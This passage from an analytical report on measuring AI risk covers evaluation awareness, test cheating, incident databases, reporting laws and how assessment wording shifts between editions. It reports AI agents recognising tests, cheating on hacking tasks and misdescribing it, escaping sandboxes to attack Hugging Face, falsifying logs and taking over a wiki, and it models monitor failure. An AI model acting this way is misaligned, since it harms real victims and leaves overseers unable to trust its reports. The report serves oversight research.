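The delay also leaves governments less time to prepare. The Center for AI Safety cites an AISI finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If the ability in the timeline is hacking, and open-weight models catch up four to seven months after the 1 July release, anyone could have that ability without safeguards starting sometime between 1 November and 1 February. A government that heard about the internal model on 1 January would have 10 to 13 months to prepare, while one that waited for the public series would have three to six.

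The relevant date depends on the risk. For fraud by ordinary criminals, it is the release date, because they cannot use a model before then. For the risk that agents escape their developer's control, the internal date matters more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

According to Mills, people in and around both companies are debating whether to keep future top models for internal use only. If the companies do, the public series could flatten while capabilities keep rising. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

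Companies could fix much of the dating problem without releasing anything. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then an internal model, might be its first to reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. An assessment team can record that date in its series next to the later release date. For more sensitive results, companies could give the internal date to a national institute in confidence, and the institute could publish it after the release.

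### When a model recognizes the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the same figure. This does not show how often the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or how often the thought changed what it did.

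Anthropic tried to measure that influence in its own audits. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The omission is serious because nobody can correct the safety results without that estimate.

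The 43% and the 96% do not belong in the same series because AISI and Anthropic used different scenarios and different measures. One counted thoughts about a test, and the other counted choices that such thoughts affected.

Some invented numbers show why the effect on behaviour matters so much. The measured rate of bad behaviour is an average over runs in which the model recognizes the test and runs in which it does not:

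measured rate = r × (rate with recognition) + (1 − r) × (rate without recognition)

Here r is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test. Compare an older model with two possible successors:

| | Older model | Successor that is better at recognizing tests | Successor that is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with recognition | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Bad behaviour with recognition | 2% | 2% | 2% |
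| Bad behaviour without recognition | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Measured rate | 12.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

In real use, where there is no test to recognize, one successor behaves badly as often as the older model did, and the other does so a quarter as often. On tests, both seem to have improved by the same amount.

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

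Recognition can also make behaviour look worse than it would be in real use, because a model may do something harmful when it believes the victims are simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. But the model's justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since the people in the original incident were real.

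OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports. If one year's testers tell a model about the monitor and the next year's do not, the two sets of transcripts are not comparable, even if every task is the same.

### Cheating on capability tests

Recognition mainly distorts measures of what a model tends to do, while cheating distorts measures of what it can do. AISI defines cheating as a forbidden or out-of-scope action that reaches the goal by a shortcut. In July 2026 it published a study of five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated some of the time, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

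No prompt told the models to cheat. Another AI model read each run's reasoning and actions and flagged cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the counts as minimums.

More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that how a company trains a model strongly influences how often it cheats. This is mildly encouraging because companies can change their training. But even at a constant rate, cheating could do more damage over time if more capable models hide it better.

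Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check. Their answers did not consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases it discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took that action anyway.

Testers must also decide how to score runs in which they catch a model cheating. Suppose a model reaches the goal in 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if testers exclude those 15 tasks. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the 15 honestly. Each rule is defensible, but switching rules between editions can by itself raise or lower the score by up to 15 points.

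### What evaluators can do

More realistic tests give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested, but realism can be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools, which let them reach real people. Making tests more realistic can also make results hard to compare over time. If better scenarios reduce the share of tests that the middle model in the table above recognises from 90% to 40%, its measured rate of bad behaviour rises from 3.8% to 12.8%, although the model is the same.

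Testers should therefore publish the recognition rate beside the score and, where they can, report the rate of bad behaviour separately for runs in which the model did and did not recognize the test. If the test-recognizing successor recognizes the test in 90% of 500 runs, 50 runs remain without recognition. It would misbehave in about 10 of those, or 20%, while the safer model would misbehave in about 15 of its 300 such runs, or 5%, so the separate rates show the difference between them. At 96% recognition, only 20 runs remain, and a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The method therefore fails when recognition is very common, which is when evaluators need it most. It also misses any recognition that the model does not write down, unless testers can examine its internal states.

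Reading transcripts remains the main defence against cheating, which AISI says seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and as far as it knows, no model has cheated in those without being caught. This work is slow, so people need AI to help with very large collections. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude may have blind spots about the behaviour of other Claude models, so it would be sensible to have a different company's model or a human team check a random sample.

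Evaluators can also compare test results with what a model does in real use. If a model misbehaves in 4% of tests and in a similar share of comparable real tasks, it probably isn't behaving much better in tests because it recognizes them. Outsiders usually need company records to make this comparison, so its quality depends on their access.

### Countries and languages without testers

Agreements between institutes mostly connect countries that already have expertise. In May 2026 AISI agreed with Australia's institute to work together on evaluation methods and share findings, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on managing AI risks. A government without such partners has to rely on what others publish.

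Safety tests cover few languages, even where testers have good access. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them now have the social and digital foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. The Network's second joint exercise covered ten. Because a few large languages have most of the speakers, the share of people left out is smaller than the share of languages, but a language with tens of millions of speakers can still be missing from every safety test.

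This affects trends as well as levels. Suppose a company improves its safeguards so that harmful answers to English test questions fall from 10% to 2%, while the rate in Hausa stays at 20%. A series based only on the English tests would show a fivefold improvement. A health ministry in northern Nigeria that relied on it would believe its citizens were much safer than they are.

### Shared facilities and secondments

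One remedy is a secure facility, shared by several countries, where their testers could work with a model on guarded computers and take away only the results. Small countries could then examine models they could not safely host themselves. AISI needed several of its own teams and help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre just to complete the first phase of its security improvements, and few governments could do the same.

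Companies have good reasons to be careful, because a stolen model cannot be recalled and outside testing has already gone wrong. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. A shared facility would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold models from several companies.

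States also have objections to outside testing. A test of a model's hacking ability shows which attacks the model can carry out, and the country that hosts the developer may not want rivals to know. The UN Panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. The United States, which will not publish its evaluation framework, seems very unlikely to let Chinese testers examine an unreleased American model.

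Secondments, in which one organisation temporarily lends staff to another, are easier to arrange. The UN Panel suggests technical secondments for regulators to build capacity. A specialist from Kenya could spend six months at an institute with early access, write test questions in Kiswahili and bring the methods home. The host institute could keep its most sensitive hacking and biology tests closed to visitors. But the sending country may have only a handful of such specialists and could lose them to better-paid jobs abroad.

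A country could use an even simpler arrangement and send questions instead of people. It could give an institute private questions in its own language, and the institute could run them on a model before its release and return the scores. The company would not have to admit another visitor, but the country would have to trust the institute to keep the questions secret and report the results honestly.

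Outside testers can close much of the language gap without special access. A ministry in Nairobi can test a public chatbot in Kiswahili today without anyone's permission. It mainly needs money to hire native speakers who can write good questions and judge the answers.

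## Counting incidents and use after release

Tests before release cannot show how often a model harms people once millions are using it, so assessments depend on incident records for this information. In March 2026, for example, someone used an apparently AI-generated voice to impersonate the daughter of a man in Washington in a $13,000 extortion scam. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case as number 1482 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit.

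A case like this reaches a database only if someone notices that AI was involved and tells the police or a journalist, and a news outlet publishes the story. An editor or a program then has to find the article, decide whether the event fits the database's definition, and check whether the database already contains it.

Some incidents are lost at every step between the event and the published count. Suppose 1,000 people in one country receive scam calls that use an artificial voice. Of these, 400 realize that the voice was artificial, and 80 of them tell the police. Four cases reach the news, and the database picks up half of those, so the published count is two. If a police campaign then doubles the number of people who report calls, the count will probably rise to about four, even though the scammers have not changed what they do.

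### Databases that depend on the press

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has automated nearly all of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else. An incident has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to check whether any describe the same event.

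The OECD says its monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in October 2026. Its growth rate is less clear, because the methodology page gives both 10 and 30 new entries a day. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, so a jump in the count around that month may come from the new method.

Merging articles into events is the weakest step. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage will probably appear as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for a month can therefore be counted as several incidents.

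The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. According to its home page, the database covers "harms or near harms", and its newest incident number in mid-November 2026 was 1828.

Incident counts depend heavily on what the editors look for. Of the 25 entries on political manipulation added between May and July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, one of the editors, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency. They may better indicate what the database usually misses, since a similar search in other small countries might well find as many incidents.

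The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify events from the AI Incident Database under five schemes, so that researchers can follow particular kinds of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. More consistent labels would help, but the tracker would still lack events that the database never received.

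All three systems over-represent places with many journalists whose work circulates widely, which in practice favours news in English. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for two Florida families to whom scammers sent fake pictures of their missing dogs, but it could easily lack a much larger fraud that only a Hausa-language radio station reported.

### Legal duties to report

Companies know about events that never reach the press, so a legal duty to report them could fill some of the gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a reporting form and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines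 of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A case in September 2026 tested the system. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers and written at least 17,000 posts there, many of them messages to each other. After outside researchers found the posts, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it is unclear which deadline applied, if any, because nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

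California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements for such models.

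Nobody outside the state government can tell how well California's incident-reporting duty works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible state assembly committee, said in August 2026, according to Mission Local, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If the first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred or companies did not report them.

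| System | Where events come from | What counts | Latest count | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News articles, which AI models sort | Harm, or events that could plausibly lead to it | About 18,100 in October 2026 | Counts long-running stories several times |
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors' searches | Harms and near harms | Numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | Depends on what editors look for |
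| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | The same events, with more labels | No separate collection | Has the same gaps as its source |
| EU duty | Companies | Serious incidents with the most powerful models on the market | At least one report, no public total | Misses what companies do not notice |
| California duty | Developers and members of the public | A short list of severe events outside evaluations | First summary due in 2027 | Narrow definition and little public detail |

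Adding these figures together can count the same incident more than once. If a company reports one breach to the EU and to three US states, and each authority publishes only an anonymous total, an assessment that adds the totals will count the breach four times. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes a shared format, with items such as the country, the industry and the people affected. A shared format makes records easier to compare. To remove duplicates, authorities would also need to give each event the same number in every record, which they could do without naming the company.

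### Why a raw count is not a trend

Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and TIME attributes part of the rise to greater media coverage. Growing use probably accounts for another part. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of being reported

Exposure is the amount of AI use, such as the number of users, hours or tasks. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, 20 in every million suffer a certain harm each year, and one case in ten gets reported. That gives 200 incidents and 20 reports. The next year use triples to 30 million people, and journalists' growing interest makes each case 1.5 times as likely to be reported:

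30 million × 20 per million × 0.15 = 90 reports

Reports have risen 4.5-fold, although each user is as safe as before. If the company had halved the incident rate over the same period, there would still be 45 reports, more than twice as many as in the first year.

To find out how the rate changed, an analyst has to divide the growth in reports by the growth in the other two quantities. Atherton's roundups show that the AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 47%. Nobody knows exactly how much use or reporting grew between those periods, and the answer depends heavily on what one assumes:

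| If AI use | Rate, if reporting is equally likely | Rate, if reporting is 1.5 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| stayed the same | up 47% | down 2% |
| grew 1.5-fold | down 2% | down 35% |
| doubled | down 27% | down 51% |

Even this overstates what the data show, because some of the 148 entries concern much older events, including a wrongful arrest from 2021.

The OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and this share has gone down. Using a share partly corrects for growing media interest, but the amount of news is a poor measure of exposure to AI. More coverage of AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share without making anyone safer.

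Analysts can sometimes estimate the chance that an incident is reported from the overlap between two databases. Suppose one lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The first database contains half of the second's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 200. The method assumes that an incident's inclusion in one database is independent of its inclusion in the other. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers tend to include and miss the same incidents, so the estimated total will be too low. Confidential reports to a regulator would make a much better second list.

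### What is known about use

Assessments most often quote exposure as the number of weekly users, such as the UN Panel's figure of over a billion. This counts a person who asks for one recipe and a programmer whose agents work all night as one user each. If the number of users doubles, each user runs agents for five times as many hours, and incidents rise fivefold, then incidents per user rise 2.5-fold while incidents per hour of agent use halve. A regulator who wants to know whether agents have become more reliable needs the hourly rate.

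For some harms, AI users are the wrong group to count. The man in Washington did not have to use AI to become a target. Exposure to voice-cloning scams is closer to the number of people with a phone, or to the number of calls scammers make, though nobody knows that second number.

Surveys can ask a representative sample of people whether they used AI in the past week and for what. They count a person who uses three chatbots once, whereas adding up the companies' totals counts that person three times. But people may not realize that a search engine or a customer service line uses AI. Yearly surveys are also slow compared with how quickly AI use can grow. According to the UN Panel, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

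Companies have much more detailed data. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies in which software sorts conversations by topic and people see only the totals for each group. These studies measure how much use is for programming or health questions, but each company chooses its own categories, period and selection of customers. An assessment team therefore cannot add up the companies' figures or compare one company's health conversations with another's.

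A common standard would first have to solve a privacy problem. Chat logs contain diagnoses, business secrets and confessions, and even a total can reveal private information if it covers only three users in a small town. Statisticians deal with this by leaving out small groups and adding a little random noise to each figure. An error of 50 hardly matters in a total of two million users, but it makes a count of 30 dangerous conversations useless, so the method works better for measuring exposure than for counting rare harms. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep usage secret, and no international body can make them publish it. As a modest first step, the largest providers could report hours of agent use by country and broad purpose, in rounded figures, twice a year.

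Open-weight models would still be missing from the companies' figures, since people can run them on their own computers. Download counts do not help much, because one download may serve a million customers or sit unused on a laptop. This gap can reverse the apparent trend in the incident rate. Suppose use on companies' own services grows from 100 to 150 units while open-weight use grows from 10 to 100, and incidents double. The incident rate then rises by a third when measured against the companies' figures, but falls by 12% when measured against all use.

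### How the databases handled the break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these systems because it received so much attention. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026).

The reporting laws contributed little. An official of California's emergency office told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 mainly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The EU's reporting duties largely exclude internal models like the one OpenAI said was mainly responsible for the attack.

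OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin a search on July 23, in which it found its own three break-ins. It published the cases on July 30. The two affected organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Without the search, these cases would almost certainly have gone unreported.

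Both public databases recorded the events, but they counted them very differently:

| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three break-ins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OECD monitor | at least 6 | at least 2 | at least 8 |

The OECD monitor's repeated entries also differ on the type of harm. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from July 21, classifies the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Four days later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classifies it as harm to property. Two more entries followed on July 28, one on July 31, and one on August 23 that combines the attack with cases from Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic's three break-ins appear together in an entry from July 30 and again in one from September 1. A chart of the monitor's data by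 type of harm would therefore be unreliable even if the total were right.

Dates are a problem too. Anthropic's earliest case happened in April, but the company did not give a date for each case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) therefore uses July 30, the day of the disclosure. A monthly chart would show a sudden wave of break-ins in July because that is when companies started looking for them.

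Anthropic published the number of test runs it had searched, a measure of exposure that most incident reports lack. Six of the roughly 141,000 runs, or 4.3 per 100,000, led to the three break-ins. This rate applies only to hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and it was too low because the search had missed the fourth case.

### What AI could copy from aviation

The AI Incident Database cites the transport sector's records, including those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as a precedent for collecting reports of failures in one place. Aviation's system developed over decades, and several parts of it would work for AI.

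Pilots can report their own mistakes with little fear of punishment. In the United States they send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to penalize them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report certain events within 72 hours and protects them from retaliation by their employers, except in cases of serious misconduct.

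Staff at AI companies could use such a protected channel. The reports that the AI Incident Database links to the Hugging Face attack include a *New York Times* article about two OpenAI employees who had warned top executives about security months earlier and been ignored. With a protected channel, a regulator might have received the same warning.

Aviation authorities also use shared categories, so a near-collision over Spain and one over Japan can go into the same statistics. AI categories will need revision more often because the systems change quickly, but the OECD's framework is a reasonable start.

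Independent investigation is probably the most valuable feature to copy. Under international rules, air accident investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave others to assign blame, and the airline does not decide what they may examine. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated OpenAI's agents had much less freedom. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

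Other strengths of aviation are hard to reproduce for AI. A plane crash is difficult to miss, whereas the victims of Anthropic's break-ins did not know anything had happened. Analysts can calculate accidents per million departures because every airliner has a registration number and every scheduled flight is recorded, but nobody registers copies of an open-weight model. Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, which gives investigators time to find a fault and airlines time to fix it, while an AI company may have replaced a model before the investigation ends. Apart from rare acts of sabotage, everyone involved in a flight wants it to land safely, but much of the harm from AI comes from criminals, who will not file reports.

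Even in aviation, voluntary reports do not measure how common a problem is, and NASA warns users of its reports about this. The reports are mainly useful for describing how things go wrong.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

Incident counts are least useful for the risks that worry governments most. Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe has the same probability every year and has not happened in five years. If the yearly probability were 45%, there would still be a 5% chance of five years without one, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a probability above 1% would take almost 300 such years, and by then AI systems would have little in common with those at the start.

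Engineers in the nuclear industry faced the same problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events that people can observe, and then combined their probabilities. For an AI agent, an invented calculation could look like this:

1. Companies run agents on a million long tasks a year.
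2. In one run in 1,000, the agent gets out of its permitted environment.
3. Monitoring misses one escape in 10.
4. One unnoticed agent in 100 reaches a system that people's lives depend on.
5. Emergency controls fail in one of 100 such cases.

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

That is one catastrophe in 100 years on average. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If monitoring misses nine in 10 escapes instead of one in 10, the average rises to nine catastrophes in 100 years. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity logs.

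Near misses provide evidence about the early steps toward a catastrophe, which happen much more often than the catastrophe itself. In late October 2026, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published its own account, and the AI Incident Database lists the case as number 1828. Epoch AI did not name the models because it could not verify which were involved, so the case cannot yet contribute to an estimate for any particular model.

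The later steps almost never occur on their own, so assessors need stress tests to study them. A company can have a team act as an escaped agent and record how long the security staff take to notice. A hospital or power company can switch off a control system during an exercise and see whether the backup works. Where there are no near misses or stress tests to draw on, assessors have to rely on experts' forecasts.

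Jackson and colleagues caution that the nuclear method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. This assumption is reasonable for a reactor, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed, and its errors can be hard to see. A calculation like the one above covers only chains of events that someone has thought of, so the total risk may be higher than its result.

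Near-miss reports can add missing chains of events if they record how far each incident went and what stopped it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's isolation and monitoring both failed, and Hugging Face itself detected the agents and shut them out.

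## How reports weigh evidence so that editions can be compared

Ministers rarely see raw test scores or incident counts. They read findings written by experts, who choose how firmly to word them. If a finding reads differently a year later, ministers need to know whether the evidence changed or only the wording.

### From studies to a sentence

Bengio and colleagues write in the second edition's summary that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment", with some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Writing this sentence required several decisions.

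The Safety Report team chose its studies from evidence published before December 2025. Bommasani (2025), a member of the report's writing group, explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report does not require peer review. Its writers judge a source by its originality, impact, and how openly it describes its methods, limitations and opposing views. This approach suits a field where much of the important evidence comes from companies and unreviewed papers, but two competent teams could apply it and pick different studies. If a study from one edition is missing from the next, readers cannot tell whether someone refuted it or the new writers preferred another.

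Medicine has a stricter method called GRADE. Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for listed faults, such as inconsistent results or a small sample, and give their reasons. Most AI studies would probably get low ratings, so the grades would not distinguish them well. The written reasons would still help, because the team writing the next edition could check whether each fault remains.

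Small choices in wording can affect whether readers can compare editions. For example, a study might estimate a 0.5% fall in employment, with a 95% interval from a 3% fall to a 2% rise. The study has not detected an effect, but it has not ruled out a 3% loss either. The phrase "shows no effect" could describe this study or a much larger one that rules out any loss above 0.1%. If the report gives the interval, readers of the next edition can see whether it has narrowed.

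The final text can also omit reviewers' objections. Bengio and colleagues incorporate feedback "where appropriate", and their industry reviewers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which sentences were disputed. Teams writing AI assessments could do the same with little extra work.

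Experts who still disagree when a report is finished need a way to say so. Bommasani describes how the climate panel's authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than a vote. When they can't agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty and may set out rival interpretations. The UN Panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That probably helped 40 people publish on time, but because one general disclaimer covers the whole document, a reader cannot tell whether one member or 15 doubted a particular finding. The Panel could print the number of dissenters beside its most disputed findings without naming anyone.

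### Putting certainty into words

The climate panel uses two scales. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and combines how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) with how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Its likelihood scale gives words a fixed range of probability. These are the main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
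| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood differ. If 20 good studies find that a method of bypassing a chatbot's safeguards works half the time, experts can say with high confidence that the next attempt is about as likely as not to succeed. If a single unreviewed paper reports that another method works 95% of the time, experts can say that success is very likely, but only with low confidence. When authors have no basis for a probability, they give only a confidence level.

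When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they understood from the climate panel's sentences, people generally placed terms such as "very likely" closer to 50% than the panel meant. Printing the numerical range next to the term reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The misunderstanding matters most for serious risks. A minister who takes "very likely" to mean 70% sees a 30% chance that the event will not happen, when the panel meant 10% at most.

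The introductions to the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report do not define such a scale. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues use "likely" for very different claims. They write that AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, though economists could dispute how many and how soon. They also write that risk management will "likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is virtually certain because there have already been many. They also apply "likely" to an estimate of present use, that adoption remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

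The UN Panel often uses "may", which is even vaguer. It writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone who thinks the probability is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both sign that sentence. This makes agreement easy, but if the Panel repeats the sentence in 2027, readers won't be able to tell from it whether the members have become more worried.

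One argument against a fixed scale is that it makes guesses look like measurements. This is a good reason to give only a confidence level where the evidence is thin. A scale also cannot replace judgement. A 2010 outside review of the climate panel found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence.

### The same findings in successive editions

The table follows three findings from the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), through its October 2025 update, to the second edition.

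| Topic | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new abilities come from | Letting models compute longer on a problem "has shown potential" | New training methods and longer computing drive much of the progress | Improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the necessary abilities; experts differ greatly about the next several years | Some models can tell tests from real use | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas; telling tests from real use has become more common |
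| Biological weapons | One company has raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several companies have added safeguards as a precaution | Multiple companies added safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices |

The evidence about the source of new abilities did change between editions. At the start of 2025, companies were betting on longer computing, and a year later it had given them models that did much better in mathematics and coding. Bengio and colleagues explain this in a passage on changes since the first edition, so an attentive reader can tell that the evidence itself changed.

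The entry on loss of control is harder to interpret. The verdict on current systems stayed the same, while the evidence that models can recognize tests grew. But the second edition's summary no longer mentions a broad consensus or describes how far experts differ about the coming years. A reader of the two summaries cannot tell whether the experts now disagree less or the writers wanted a shorter summary.

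More companies took precautions against biological weapons. This could mean that models had become more dangerous, that tests had become less able to rule out danger, or that companies had become more careful. The second edition gives the companies' reason, which is useful, but the number of companies taking precautions doesn't measure how much a model helps a novice make such weapons.

The November 2025 update, which was mainly about safeguards, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The second edition counted 12 companies that "published or updated" such frameworks in 2025. The numbers match but use different definitions, so a company that published its framework in 2024 and did not update it in 2025 would belong only in the first count.

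A change in definition can also look like progress. If the next edition replaced the current half-hour figure for tasks that agents complete "reliably" with METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-5, the reported task length would more than quadruple even if AI had not improved.

Forecasts also change between editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the first edition, projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute (computing power) as the largest models published in 2023. Eight months later, the first edition gave a single figure of roughly 100 times, the upper end of the earlier range.

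That projection falls due this month, but it would be difficult to score because it applies only "if recent trends continue", gives no probability, and does not name its 2023 baseline model. Outside estimates of the computing power behind closed models are also uncertain. The report could have avoided most of these problems by adding one sentence.

Bengio and colleagues do more than many teams to help readers compare editions. They open with a list of key developments and describe updates and evidence gaps in each section. However, a list of developments mostly covers what is new in the world and omits findings that the writers withdrew, merged or reworded.

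### Standing questions

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) puts the same questions to a new panel every five years. A standing committee sets the questions and recruits the researchers who answer them. According to AI100's website, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed AI100 after an expert panel in 2008–09 found its questions about AI's future too large for a single study.

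The first AI100 report, in 2016, examined eight areas of city life (Grosz and Stone (2018), *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). The 2021 panel answered 12 standing questions and two others (AIhub (2021), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released*). For the third report, in November 2026, the panel answered 12 standing questions and compared developments with the previous panel's assessments (Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). After ten years, AI100 therefore has only two comparable sets of answers, which is too few to show whether a change is speeding up.

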